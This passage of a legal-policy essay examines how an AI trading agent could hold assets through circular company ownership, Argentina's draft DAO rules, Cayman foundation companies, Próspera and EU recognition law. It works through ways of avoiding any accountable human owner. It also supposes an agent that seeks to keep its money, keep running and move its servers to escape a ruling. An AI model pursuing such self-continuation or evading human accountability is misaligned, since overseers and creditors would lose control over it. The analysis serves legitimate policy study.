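Each company is then the other's only member, as in LoPucki's dyad. Argentina's present companies act prohibits using cross-shareholdings to form a company or increase its capital. The new law would repeal that act, and the draft's articles on relations between companies (24 to 27) contain no such ban. Article 148 allows a company to buy its own shares only in a few cases, which does block a simpler version in which a company buys all of them. A judge who objected to the circular ownership could still try to use article 3 against it.

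Even if the circle were lawful, it would leave humans in charge. B owns A, but B's human administrator casts B's vote at A's meetings, and A's administrator casts A's vote at B's. One person could probably fill both posts. Article 80 bars administrators from acting as proxies at their own company's meetings, but it exempts the legal representative of a corporate member. Anyone who held both posts would control $10 million, with no owner able to dismiss them.

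The agent can dismiss a disobedient nominee in an American dyad, but in Argentina the circle would protect the nominee from the agent. The bylaws could require the administrator to follow the agent's decisions, but the right to sue over a breach would belong mainly to the company and its members, and the administrator would act for all of them.

The agent would be safer if a memberless foreign entity owned the Argentine company and could dismiss its administrator. Article 169 would allow this because it recognises foreign companies and applies the law of the place that chartered them. To hold more than 10%, the foreign entity would have to register in Argentina and appoint a representative. The Argentine charter would then add little to the arrangement beyond the involvement of another human.

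If the last administrator resigned, the company would not end at once. A substitute would take over, and if there were none, a supervisory body or any member could act to fill the vacancy. Article 153 dissolves a company after a year in which its governing bodies cannot function and a court cannot repair the situation. In doubtful cases the draft favours the company's survival. The registry can also strike off inactive companies, but only if they have filed no accounts for ten financial years. An agent that held the passwords could meanwhile keep trading, though nobody could sign a contract or instruct a lawyer on the company's behalf.

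### The DAO articles

The draft includes a separate type of company, the DAO, that gives its human representative less to do. Articles 258 to 265 allow DAOs that run wholly or partly on a protocol, the technical and governance rules that determine how they work. Article 260 requires at least one human legal representative, who acts for the DAO whenever an act needs a human. The general company rules apply only where they fit this type, so a lawyer could argue that a DAO needs no administrator under article 88 because the protocol already makes the decisions.

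That argument matters because the two roles carry different duties. The administrator of an automated company must supervise its AI system. A DAO's representative is liable only for intentional harm, abuse of power, or breaches of the law, the bylaws or the instructions of the competent body. If the protocol is that body, the representative can usually best avoid liability by following its instructions. A DAO would therefore suit the trading agent's role as decision-maker better than an automated company would, although the automated company attracted nearly all the publicity.

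The developer could also leave easily. As promoter, the person who signs the founding document, they would have unlimited liability for the costs of setting up the DAO. Once registered, the DAO would take over those debts, and the promoter would be free of them. The DAO would pay from its own assets for any harm it caused, including harm from the protocol's automatic actions.

In return, the draft requires the founding document to name the promoter and the representative and to identify the code by its blockchain address and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does. Any replacement of the protocol must be registered within 30 days. The developer could defeat the purpose of this rule by registering a small, fixed program that passes every decision to the agent, since the register would then identify that program and contain no information about the agent. Officials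 would need a court order to inspect any part of the protocol covered by trade secrecy.

The protocol must also prevent anyone from acquiring a share before the DAO has identified them. A DAO that removed this check would dissolve automatically. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of Bitcoin Argentina, told Reuters that an industry built around anonymity would struggle with the requirement. A representative of the president's press office replied that anonymous DAOs could keep operating outside the regime, without its legal benefits.

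Identifying the shareholders might not defeat the developer's plan. If two companies held all the shares, the DAO could identify both, but there might be no human beneficial owner to report. The draft requires DAOs to have technical means of answering the authorities' requests about beneficial owners, but it has no rule for a DAO without a beneficial owner. Article 265 lists permanent loss of the protocol among the special grounds for dissolution but does not list loss of the human representative, so a court would have to apply the general rules if the representative were lost.

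### The rival bill

The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a bill in the Chamber of Deputies, would update the 1972 act instead of replacing it. One of its guiding principles is that every company structure must have at least one responsible, identifiable human domiciled in Argentina.

It too would create automated companies, with full legal personality and limited liability. Article 21 requires each company to have a compliance officer at all times. The officer is responsible for ensuring that the system operates lawfully and that the company meets its obligations to the tax office, workers and consumers. If the post stays empty for more than 30 days, the company loses its limited liability for debts that arise during the vacancy. Administrators and members who consented to or tolerated the vacancy must then pay those debts personally.

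The bill includes several safeguards that Kargieman proposed and the government left out. Companies above a certain size or level of risk would need insurance against harm from their systems. They would all have to keep records that let a court reconstruct important automated decisions. Registering critical algorithms would be voluntary, but a company that registered them would gain a presumption that its compliance officer had been diligent. These provisions do not include Kargieman's off switch.

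The trading agent's company would have more difficulty here than under the government's draft. A beneficial owner is anyone who holds more than 10% of the capital or votes, or who controls the company by other means. The company would also have to search through every layer of companies for the human who ultimately controls it or benefits from it. Its application would not be complete until it had identified that person, so a company owned in a circle could not register honestly. The developer could register as the owner and complete the circle later, but the company would then be hiding a change that its public file should show.

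The penalty for a vacancy relies on members having something to lose. If A and B are each other's only member, making the members pay adds nothing to the assets that creditors could already reach. The human administrators could still be liable if they let the vacancy continue. Insurance would help victims more, provided the policy stayed in force after the compliance officer left.

### Progress in the Senate

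The government filed its bill in the Senate as PE-193/26, and the text appears to be the May draft. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes passages on automated companies and DAOs from the filed bill, and they match the draft word for word. Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14*, which defends the provincial senate's powers against the bill, objects to six articles by number. In the draft, the articles with those numbers deal with company registries and their procedures, which a province would object to.

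The Senate's General Legislation Committee began work on the bill on June 24 with presentations by Sturzenegger and two other officials. The bill then stalled until the committee revived it on August 11, as Ybarra reported in *Senado* (2026). Those invited included Kargieman, a state prosecutor and the head of the anti-money-laundering agency, according to El Litoral's *El Senado retomó el debate por la reforma integral*. The guest list reflected concern about who would answer for automated decisions and who would really control a DAO.

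Much of the opposition did not concern AI. El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* describes an August 19 hearing at which registry officials from La Pampa and La Rioja complained that the bill would invade provincial powers. The lawyer Eduardo Favier Dubois wanted the Senate to reject the bill and update the existing act. Duprat defended the bill as modern and balanced. The committee's chair, Nadia Márquez, called one more hearing for the following week to finish taking evidence.

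By late August the government had agreed to change article 14. According to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*, the new wording would require automated companies to have identifiable humans responsible for them, even if algorithms make some of the decisions. Allied senators had made this a condition because they did not want companies to use a program, or the company's own assets, to dilute responsibility. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, was negotiating the change after the Senate defeated another Sturzenegger project, a land law reform. Sources told the newspaper that Sturzenegger accepted the new wording and helped draft it.

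The committee had not yet issued its report. Both chambers would have to pass the bill, and it would take effect 180 days after publication. El Cronista did not give the final wording, which matters because a nominee could fill the role if the responsible human only had to be identifiable. If that person had to pay for harm the company could not cover, few people would accept the post without real power over the agent.

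Argentina, the would-be host that has promoted itself most, was therefore moving towards the rule that many supporters of national limits want. Demand had also been modest so far. The president's press office told Reuters in July that no company or investment commitment was connected to the bill. Maria Gisele Cano, a company lawyer in Buenos Aires province, had received a little over a dozen inquiries about the bill, from Argentina and abroad.

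### Laws already in force

The table compares the Argentine proposals with five forms that founders can already use. In all of them the entity pays its debts from its own assets, and members normally risk only what they put in.

| Law | Members | Human manager or representative | Identities the law asks for | If no human remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, automated company (government draft) | People or companies | Human administrator, or a human whom a corporate administrator appoints | Members and administrators | Dissolution after a year of paralysis that a court cannot repair |
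| Argentina, DAO (government draft) | Identified holders | Human legal representative | Promoter, representative and every holder | No special rule |
| Argentina, rival bill | People or companies | Compliance officer domiciled in Argentina | Beneficial owners above 10%, or with control | Limited liability stops for new debts after 30 days |
| Vermont blockchain LLC (2018) | People or companies | None | Registered agent | Can probably continue if companies are its members |
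| Wyoming DAO LLC (2021) | People or companies | None | Registered agent, and the smart contract used | Can probably continue if companies are its members |
| Wyoming nonprofit association (2024) | At least 100 | None | None on formation | Uncertain |
| Marshall Islands DAO LLC (2022) | People or companies | None, but a local agent | Holders of large stakes | Uncertain |
| Cayman foundation company (2017) | None needed after formation | Directors, who may be companies, and a licensed secretary | Beneficial owners, or a senior manager | Can continue without members if it has a supervisor |

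#### Vermont and Wyoming

In Vermont, an LLC that uses a blockchain for a material part of its business can elect a special status. Its operating agreement can then assign some or all of the company's governance to software. The agreement must also describe the company's purpose, explain how people become members, and set out what happens after a security breach. These provisions made lawyers more confident about contracts they could probably have written anyway. The status would give the trading agent little beyond what Bayern's construction already provides.

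Wyoming went further with a 2021 law that allowed an LLC to declare itself an "algorithmically managed" DAO, which placed management in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Amendments in 2022 dropped that category and placed management in the members, or in the members together with smart contracts. The law also requires that a DAO's smart contracts be modifiable. In practice, this may not exclude LoPucki's extreme case, in which no human can alter the algorithm, because the power to modify a contract can belong to a program, so the agent could hold it.

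Both states based their LLC law on the uniform act, which dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member, and neither has a special exception to that rule. The developer would therefore need two companies that are each other's members, or a larger ring. Under the Treasury's 2025 exemption, these companies would not have to report their owners to the federal government. If a court accepted this arrangement, it would provide almost everything in Brakel's "thin" version of personality, but the rights would belong to the companies, not the agent.

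Wyoming's 2024 law allows a decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, to own property and go to court in its own name. A DUNA can run a profitable business, but it must devote the profits to its nonprofit purpose and cannot pay dividends. These restrictions would put off most founders, but an AI agent that aims only to keep its money and continue operating does not need dividends. However, keeping an AI system running might not count as a common nonprofit purpose, so the agent would probably have to support something else as well.

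The association must also have at least 100 members who have joined by mutual consent. If companies count as members, the developer could create 100 of them for about $7,000, based on the price of about $70 per company that LoPucki found in the cheapest places. A judge could reasonably object that companies under one controller have not joined by mutual consent. The law is designed for online communities with thousands of token holders and fits an agent acting alone much less well.

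#### The Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands opened its nonprofit company law to DAOs in 2021, and the DAO Act of 2022 extended the option to for-profit DAOs. A DAO can register as an LLC, record its members' interests on a blockchain and let smart contracts carry out its decisions. Amendments in 2023 let these LLCs divide into series, each with separate assets and debts. They also provided that tokens with voting rights but no economic rights are not securities under Marshallese law.

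The trading agent could use series to hold $1 million in each of ten compartments, so that a customer with a claim against one could not normally reach the money in the other nine. An American court might not respect those divisions if the money were in an American bank, since many states have no comparable form.

The country asks for the identity of members who hold more than 25% of a DAO. In a dyad each company has a single member with 100%, so the registry would ask who controls that member. If five companies held 20% each, none would cross the threshold directly, but an official who traced indirect control would still find the same agent behind all five, and no human to name on the form. The Act comes close to what the developer wants, but it was written for groups of people who use software to govern themselves. No one has tested whether it would allow an organisation with no people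 in it.

#### The Cayman foundation company

The Cayman Islands introduced the foundation company in October 2017. It is a company in most respects, but once formed, it can continue without members if its constitution permits this and it has a supervisor. LoPucki's Cayman example was the LLC, which needs members. Crypto projects often use foundation companies to hold their money and sign contracts, and some lawyers now propose them for AI-driven entities.

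The developer would form the foundation company, transfer the agent and the $10 million to it, and then stop being a member. The company's only purpose could be to own and operate the agent, because a Cayman foundation company does not have to benefit anyone. A Swiss foundation with the same purpose might fail. The Cayman company's bylaws could require the directors to carry out the agent's decisions. The directors and the supervisor can be companies, so the developer could appoint companies that the agent already controls.

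Among the laws in the table, the foundation company law most closely matches the developer's plan. The foundation company would own the money outright and could sue in its own name. No shareholder could sell it or wind it up. The founder would not need to set up a ring of owners or argue over what a 180-day period means. The agent would still own nothing, and a court could remove its influence by replacing the directors.

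One human check remains, because every foundation company must have a secretary who holds a Cayman licence to provide company management services, and its registered office must be at the secretary's address. The secretary does not run the company and cannot simply overrule its directors, but the firm acting as secretary must follow rules against money laundering and could lose its licence for breaking them. Cayman law also requires the company to identify its beneficial owners. If it has none, it must name a senior managing official, and a licensed firm would probably refuse to name an AI system. The developer would then have to find a person willing to be named, or a secretary willing to overlook that nobody was.

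## Próspera and other special zones as hosts

A special economic zone is an area where a state applies different tax, commercial or regulatory law than in the rest of its territory. If the state lets the zone write its own company law, the zone can act much faster than Argentina's Congress. Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, already invites AI agents to form companies. But Honduras gave Próspera the power to charter companies, and has been trying since 2022 to take it back.

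### How Honduras delegated its company law

The zone grew out of the "charter city", an idea the economist Paul Romer proposed in 2009. A poor country would let a thinly populated area operate under new institutions to attract investment. Honduras invited Romer to help. Astral Codex Ten's *Prospectus On Próspera* retells his account that he fell out with the government after it negotiated with a company without telling him.

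The Supreme Court struck down the first version of the scheme in October 2012. Congress dismissed four of the judges that December and amended the constitution the following month, according to PeaceLink's *Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an activist account hostile to the zones. Eight months later, a detailed law created zones for employment and economic development, or ZEDEs, with wide autonomy over taxes, customs, courts, labour and security. The court upheld the new framework in 2014.

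The executive appointed the members of CAMP, the national committee that supervised the zones. Próspera's promoter, the Delaware company Honduras Próspera Inc., obtained approval for its zone in December 2017. A year later the zone adopted the Roatán Common Law Code, which brought Anglo-American-style law into a civil-law country. Separate statutes on arbitration, taxes, regulated industries and company registration followed in 2019.

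A statute could take effect without a vote by CAMP if the committee did not reject it in time. Próspera ZEDE's published index of statutes shows that the law on company registration reached the committee on September 20, 2019, and counted as approved on November 19, the last day for rejecting it. Several other statutes passed the same way. Under this procedure, the zone could have adopted a law for AI-run companies in about two months without a vote in the national legislature.

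The promoter also has a large say in what the zone proposes. A Honduran appointee called the technical secretary sits on the zone's council, but Próspera ZEDE lists at least four other members as representatives of the promoter. A private company, North Bay GSP, provides the public services, and the financial regulator is one of its divisions. Commercial disputes go mainly to arbitration, and the group set up an arbitration centre, which is a Texas LLC.

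### Regulation by choice

In Próspera, a firm in a regulated industry can choose Honduran law, the law of any of about thirty approved countries, or a rule tailored to the zone, according to *Honduras Próspera*, on the website of the zone's co-founder, Erick Brimen. A builder, for instance, can follow Roatán's ordinary regulations or work under the zone's common law with enhanced liability (Próspera ZEDE, *GSP Standards of Care Construction*, 2025).

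Enhanced liability means that a firm with fewer rules to follow pays more when it causes harm. The Charter Cities Institute's *Prospera, ZEDE Legislation and More* describes the penalty as treble damages and says that any resident, or the zone itself, can sue a firm that breaches the regulations it has chosen. A separate statute on financial responsibility relies on insurance to ensure that firms can pay. An insurer that expects large claims should charge more or demand precautions, thereby doing some of a regulator's work.

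The trading agent example shows why the insurance matters more than the treble damages. With $10 million in the agent's account, its company could pay treble damages on fraud losses of up to about $3.3 million. If the losses were larger, the company couldn't pay the full award, and only an insurer could pay the rest.

An insurer is a weak check if it wants the zone to grow. As of August 2023, Próspera reported that the only insurer in the zone was the insurer of last resort, an affiliate of the company that provides the public services. Any insurer would lose money by underpricing coverage for a risky agent, but an affiliate's group might accept the loss to attract more firms.

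Próspera is unusually friendly to cryptocurrency. It recognised bitcoin as legal tender in April 2022 and accepts approved cryptocurrencies for registry fees, such as the $50 that a foreign corporation pays to register. An AI agent with a crypto wallet could therefore pay the registry without a bank account. Ordinary money is harder to avoid, since the Próspera group's payments business uses a Wyoming company registered with the US Treasury's financial-crime unit as its payment agent.

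### Companies for AI agents

By June 2026, Próspera was advertising directly to AI agents. Its *A jurisdiction for AI agents* offers them "legal personality — not personhood" and explains that an agent can form a company from start to finish through a public programming interface. Company formation is the first service for agents, and Próspera promises others as its policy and infrastructure develop.

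Próspera offers less than the slogan suggests. The legal person is the company, not the agent, as in Wyoming and the Cayman Islands, although in Próspera the software can do the filing. Próspera also promises to apply the same identity, sanctions and beneficial ownership checks as it would to a human client.

Neither that page nor Próspera's published guides to company formation make clear whether the company needs a human member or manager. The certificate that creates an LLC states its name, office and registered agent (a local contact for official papers). Próspera's list of entities, from LLCs to statutory trusts and limited cooperative associations, closely resembles the list in the American uniform acts. If the zone also copied their membership rules, companies could be members, and LoPucki's pair of companies that own each other would probably work there.

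The residency requirement brings a human into the process of forming a company. According to Frazee's *Forming an Entity*, whoever creates a company must be a resident or e-resident of the zone, or hire a representative who is. An e-resident has no permanent presence in Próspera but signs its Agreement of Coexistence, a contract setting out both sides' rights and duties. Full e-residency costs $130 a year, according to Próspera. Próspera ZEDE's *Text of PZ Amended Charter* (2026) allows for e-residents in the registry of entities as well as the registry of persons, so a company can apparently be an e-resident.

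Someone nevertheless needs a personal residency to use the zone's platform. Próspera warns that without an active resident representative, the owner loses access to the company's account, may miss annual reports and tax filings, and could eventually lose the company's residency. This rule governs access to a website, not control over the company. A representative could renew the residency and approve whatever the agent submitted.

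The developer in the example could sign up as an e-resident, give the agent the login details and let it form two companies that own each other. The agent could keep paying the fees from its wallet after the developer left. The arrangement might last until the residency came up for renewal, or until someone asked who the human beneficial owner was. The honest answer would be that there is none, and Próspera has not explained what it would do in that case.

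### Repeal, a court ruling and a treason complaint

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after campaigning against the zones, and Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022. Hugo Noé Pino, a member of Castro's party, told junge Welt (*Warum gibt es dieses Projekt noch?*, 2026) that the National and Liberal parties had voted for the repeal too. Congress also began to remove the zones from the constitution but never finished.

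Honduras Próspera Inc. and two affiliates took Honduras to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body attached to the World Bank. The company's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) sets out several grounds, including a stability agreement that the company signed with Honduras in 2021. The company also argues that it is owed 50 years of stability because an investment treaty between Honduras and Kuwait guarantees that period for the zones, and a trade treaty requires Honduras to treat American investors no worse than those of other countries.

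The investors first claimed about $10.7 billion but had cut the claim to $1.63 billion by April 2026, according to Mealey's *Island City Investors Want Honduras To ‘See Reason’ Or Pay $1.63 Billion* (2026). IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still gave $10.8 billion that month. The tribunal has not awarded anything, but it had earlier rejected Honduras's argument that the investors should first have gone through the Honduran courts, as Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025) reported.

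On September 20, 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional amendment and the ZEDE law had been unconstitutional from the beginning (*ex tunc*). According to a timeline from Próspera, the zone paused new e-residency applications, but in October its technical secretary, Jorge Colindres, decided that it could keep operating. That month the municipality of Roatán sent police to close a Texas outsourcing firm with at least 37 local employees. The mayor complained that the firm had no municipal permit and paid no municipal taxes. The zone replied that its own permits and taxes applied instead, according to La Prensa's *Próspera denuncia ataque ilegal contra empresa extranjera que opera bajo régimen Zede*.

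Nasry Asfura, a business-friendly conservative whose National Party had backed the zones, became president on January 27, 2026. Honduras had left ICSID under Castro, and Asfura rejoined it in August 2026. But he has not restored the ZEDE law, and his government still contests the investors' claim. La Prensa's *PGR reduce en 68% los pagos a bufetes internacionales durante 2026* (2026) reports that the state's legal office has kept one law firm on the case at $150,000 a year, after paying two firms $840,000 in 2025.

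The same office filed a criminal complaint on September 21, 2026, accusing Colindres and another lawyer, Alberto Hernández Franks, of treason and usurping public functions. Six days earlier, Colindres had allegedly sworn in Hernández as the zone's "civil prosecutor", with powers including forced tax collection. According to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026), Honduras Próspera Inc. responded that it was not a party to the complaint, proposed talks on which rules now applied to it, and promised more than $1 billion of investment if it could reach an agreement to operate.

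A friendlier government was therefore not enough to secure the zone, perhaps because a president cannot simply set aside a constitutional ruling. A settlement might let the businesses stay under ordinary Honduran law. Noé Pino thinks the zone already works more like an industrial park than a separate jurisdiction, because it lacks its own judges and the national police can enter at any time. An industrial park has no power to charter companies, though it can provide offices and tax breaks.

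### If the charter was never valid

The state's legal office argues that CAMP's appointments, and everything done under them, are legally invalid. CAMP appointed the technical secretary and approved the zone's charter. If the argument is right, the company registry and every company on it are at risk, including those formed before the repeal.

Próspera disputes this, arguing that Honduran law limits the effect of such rulings on matters already settled and that the constitution protects rights people acquired under earlier laws. It also points to a passage in the 2024 ruling that protects investment and property acquired in good faith. Yet Próspera's *Legal Stability Disclosure and Disclaimer* (2025) lists "legal entities" among the things at risk and requires users to waive any claim against the group if the risk materialises.

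An ordinary company could probably survive the loss of its charter because its human owners could claim its assets. They could argue that the property, bought in good faith, was really theirs and move it to a new company elsewhere, though they would risk personal liability for the old company's debts.

The trading agent's company has nobody in that position. If a court decides that two companies that own each other never existed, the $10 million has no owner except perhaps the developer who put it there. The agent cannot claim the money, and the protection for good-faith property would be of little use without an owner. The default rule of attribution could also make the developer responsible for the agent's trades again, years after the developer left.

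The investors' claim would not help either. All three claimants are American companies, and the treaty they invoke protects American investors. A company with only a zone charter is not American, though one owned by a Wyoming LLC might benefit indirectly. Even if the investors won, Honduras could pay them compensation without restoring the registry.

The agent could protect its company by moving it before a court ruled, for example by converting it to a Delaware company or selling its assets to one. Waiting would be risky because a conversion requires a valid company, and the new jurisdiction might ask for proof that one exists. The promoter's group has spread its risk similarly. Its disclaimer lists six American companies and four ordinary Honduran ones, alongside those that depend on the zone.

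### Zones with stronger backing

Próspera's troubles do not make every zone a bad host. The table compares four others that have published rules for digital assets or DAOs.

| Zone | Where its power comes from | What it offers | Who could change or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Global Market | Federal law of the United Arab Emirates and the law of Abu Dhabi | Foundations for blockchain projects, since 2023 | The federation or the emirate |
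| Ras Al Khaimah's digital-assets zone | The law of Ras Al Khaimah, another emirate | Associations for DAOs, since 2024 | The emirate, or the federation through national law |
| Catawba Digital Economic Zone | The law of the Catawba Indian Nation, a tribe in South Carolina | DAOs in the form of LLCs or nonprofit associations | The tribe or the US Congress |
| Gelephu Mindfulness City | A royal charter and the law of Bhutan | Singapore's company law and Abu Dhabi's financial rules | Bhutan |

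Abu Dhabi Global Market is the best protected of the four against legal collapse. The UAE constitution provides for financial free zones, and federal law exempts them from its civil and commercial rules. The zone applies English common law and has its own courts. Its blockchain foundations can own assets and let token holders vote, but a council governs each foundation. Federal criminal and money-laundering laws still apply, so a foundation that could not identify anyone behind it would have difficulty there.

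Ras Al Khaimah's zone is aimed more directly at DAOs, with one form of association for small groups and another for large ones. It has less independence because it is an ordinary free zone, where federal commercial law applies. LoPucki found that offshore companies in Ras Al Khaimah needed no human, but those companies belong to a separate registry, so his finding does not carry over to the DAO associations.

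The Catawba zone would give an agent a charter inside the United States, close to dollar banks. But Congress has broad power to override tribal law, and a 1993 settlement gave South Carolina considerable authority over the tribe's affairs. If Congress banned companies without an accountable human, the zone could not stay outside the ban as a foreign island could.

Gelephu, a new city planned on Bhutan's border with India, adopted Singapore's statutes in bulk at the end of 2024, including a Companies Act that requires every director to be a natural person. A zone that borrows a respected legal system to reassure investors may therefore also import a requirement for human directors. Gelephu would have to amend the act before an AI system could formally direct a company, and each such change would make the borrowed law less reassuring to investors.

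All four zones depend on another government, just as Próspera does, but those governments differ in how likely they are to change their minds. Abu Dhabi's rulers created their zone, profit from it and do not face a competitive election, whereas the Honduran party that created Próspera lost one. An agent that wanted to keep its money for decades might well prefer Abu Dhabi's zone, because voters could not repeal its laws.

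### Safe experiment or escape from democracy

Supporters see a zone as a way to test new law on a small scale. They argue that people who live or register there have agreed to its rules, a bad rule affects few of them, and other places can copy a good one. The Charter Cities Institute argues that firms could enter a new market at almost no regulatory cost, since an American firm could keep following American rules. It concedes that implementation will be hard to get right.

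This argument works best for activities that stay in the zone. A new building standard mainly endangers the people who use the building. But a company run by an AI agent can trade with the whole world from its first day, and most of its customers will never have signed an Agreement of Coexistence. They may also lack the special right Próspera gives its residents to sue over broken regulations. To keep the trial small, a zone would have to cap the company's assets, limit whom it could trade with, or require insurance from an independent insurer.

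Próspera is still small enough to limit the damage. It claims more than 500 active companies and more than 1,700 residents from 40 countries, according to la diaria's *Próspera*. But the number of residents is a poor measure of how much harm one of those companies could cause, and an agent could use the programming interface to add more companies cheaply.

Fernando García Rodríguez, who was Castro's commissioner against the zones, told la diaria that Próspera had tried to become "a state within another state" and was an experiment in eliminating the state. Residents of Crawfish Rock, the neighbouring village, complained that nobody had properly consulted them. After the repeal, Luisa Connor, who leads the village council, said she could "sleep freely", according to Crowell & Moring's *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras*.

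The makeup of the council and the laws that passed by tacit approval support the critics. But Honduran voters kept a good deal of control, since they elected a president who had promised to abolish the zones, and Congress then repealed the law. Arbitration has not reversed the repeal, although the risk of paying $1.63 billion could discourage Honduras from enforcing it. As with Argentina's bill, people in other countries have no such control over the zones.

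## Whether other countries must recognise the entity

A charter from Abu Dhabi or the Cayman Islands may be secure in the place that issued it, but the company's brokers, banks and customers will mostly be in other countries. If the company sues one of them, or a creditor tries to seize its money, a foreign judge has to decide what legal effect the charter has in that country. The judge will turn to the conflict of laws, the rules courts use to decide which country's law applies to a dispute.

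A court must decide whether a foreign company exists as a legal person and which law governs its internal affairs, such as who may instruct its directors and whether its members must pay its debts. Under the incorporation theory, the court answers both questions by the law of the place that chartered the company, while under the real seat theory it uses the law of the place from which managers actually run the company. A company chartered abroad but run locally may therefore have to be formed again under local law before it can sue in a country that follows the real seat theory.

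Germany traditionally followed the real seat theory, and the European Court of Justice's *Überseering* (2002) sets out the German Federal Court's reasons for doing so. If the place of incorporation determines which law governs a company, its founders can pick the law that suits them best, even though the company also affects outsiders and the country where it operates. Germany wanted to protect creditors through its rules on share capital, and employees through their seats on company boards. The same objection applies to a jurisdiction that charters AI-controlled entities to do business in other countries.

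American courts apply a version of the incorporation theory called the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the chartering state governs relations among a company, its managers and its owners. The US Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) that without the doctrine a company could face conflicting demands from several states. The doctrine does not cover dealings with outsiders. A Delaware judge would apply Cayman law to decide whether the trading agent may direct the company's board, but not to decide whether the company had defrauded an American customer.

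The real seat theory assumes that a company is managed from an identifiable place. German courts look for the place where management's basic decisions are carried out day to day. The trading agent might run on servers in Finland, while a nominee signs papers in Cyprus and the registered office is on the island. A court could treat any of these places as the seat, and the agent could move its servers if the ruling was unfavourable.

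### The Arab fund and the Indian temple

English courts have long followed the incorporation theory. In 1728 the Dutch West India Company won a case in London after its opponents argued that English law did not recognise foreign corporations. The House of Lords cited that case in *Arab Monetary Fund v. Hashim and Others* (1991) when it stated the modern rule. English courts recognise a corporate body created by the law of a state that Britain recognises, on the basis of comity, the respect that states show for each other's laws.

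Twenty Arab states and Palestine had agreed in 1976 to set up the Fund. It alleged that its former director-general had stolen about $50 million and that several banks had helped him launder much of it. The banks replied that the Fund could not sue, because English courts do not enforce treaties that Parliament has not made part of English law. The Court of Appeal agreed by two to one. The Lords reversed the decision because the United Arab Emirates, where the Fund had its head office, had given it legal personality by decree in 1977.

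Lord Templeman also gave a practical reason. The Fund had more than $235 million on deposit in London, and that money had to belong to someone who could sue for it. The trial judge, Leonard Hoffmann, had written that the rule avoids the inconvenience of entities that exist in one country but not in another. Both arguments would help an island company with $10 million in a London account. But the Fund had governors, a board and a human director-general, and only the director-general could start a lawsuit for it, so the Lords did not have to consider an entity with no humans in it.

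In the same year, the Court of Appeal heard *Bumper Development Corporation Ltd v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, in which an Indian temple claimed a bronze statue of the god Shiva that police had seized in London. Indian law treated the temple as a legal person, but English law would not have done so for a temple in England. Although Lord Justice Purchas admitted the difficulty of accepting as a claimant something "little more than a pile of stones", the court let the temple sue.

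If the island declared the trading agent itself a person instead of chartering a company, the temple case would probably be the best English precedent. It shows that an English court can recognise a kind of person that English law would not create, but not that it would recognise every kind. A human representative acted for the temple to recover its own stolen property, and the judges found nothing in this contrary to English public policy. They might view an agent with no accountable human differently.

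English judges treat foreign law as a question of fact, which the parties prove through experts. If a Próspera company sued in London, each side could call a Honduran lawyer to testify on whether its charter was ever valid. According to the digest of the temple case, a judge may not reject uncontradicted expert evidence unless it is patently absurd. If the company's opponent failed to hire an expert, the judge might therefore have to accept a doubtful charter as valid.

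### Companies from within the European Union

The European Court of Justice has largely stopped member states from applying the real seat theory to each other's companies. The change began with *Centros v Erhvervs-og Selskabsstyrelsen* (1999). Two Danes had formed a British company, Centros Ltd, to do business only in Denmark. They openly said they wanted to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement, according to worker-participation.eu, and the Danish registry refused to register a branch. The court ruled that Denmark could not refuse.

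Überseering, a Dutch company, owned a garage and a motel in Düsseldorf and sued a German builder for about 1.16 million marks over defective paintwork. By then, two Germans living in Düsseldorf had bought all its shares. The German courts concluded that its management had moved to Germany, and dismissed the claim because a Dutch company run from Germany had no legal capacity there. The company could still be sued, however, and another German court had ordered it to pay architects' fees.

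The European Court of Justice held that Germany had to recognise the company's capacity to sue. Protecting creditors, employees or the tax authorities may justify some restrictions on a company from another member state, but it cannot justify denying that the company exists. In *Inspire Art* (2003), the court went further and struck down Dutch rules that imposed minimum capital requirements and extra director liability on foreign companies that did almost all their business in the Netherlands.

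The European Court of Justice's *Polbud* (2017) concerned the redomiciliation of a Polish company that wanted to become a Luxembourg company while, according to the Polish court, keeping its head office in Poland. Polish law required the company to liquidate first. The European Court found this requirement disproportionate and repeated that choosing a country for its more favourable law is not in itself abuse. States can still act against fraud, but they may not presume it whenever a company moves. A 2019 directive now requires authorities to block conversions whose purpose is abusive or fraudulent.

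These rulings protect only companies formed under the law of a member state. The island company does not qualify, but it could own a subsidiary that does. In *Überseering* the court attached little importance to who had bought the shares. If Cyprus chartered a subsidiary run by the trading agent, Germany would have to recognise it, even though Germany requires its own limited companies to have a human director. The treaty freedom excludes non-profit bodies, so a foundation that existed only to keep the agent running might not qualify.

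Burri (2018), in *Free Movement of Algorithms*, applies the case law to companies built by Bayern's method and concludes that member states must recognise them. In his view, a state may act only where no human controls the AI system, and then only to make its law enforceable. For example, it could require the company to name a responsible person on its letterhead or in a register. That person would answer for the company's crimes. Burri considers refusing recognition unlawful because it would not help enforcement and would go further than enforcement requires.

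*Überseering* strongly supports Burri's conclusion about recognition, but the court has never ruled on a company without humans, and Burri expressed doubt elsewhere about how far states would tolerate new uses of company forms. His letterhead rule is less secure because, in *Inspire Art*, the court also struck down Dutch disclosure requirements that went beyond the list in a European directive. A duty to name a responsible human might fail for the same reason. The Union could remove this doubt by adding the duty to its own legislation.

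### A Swiss company run from Germany

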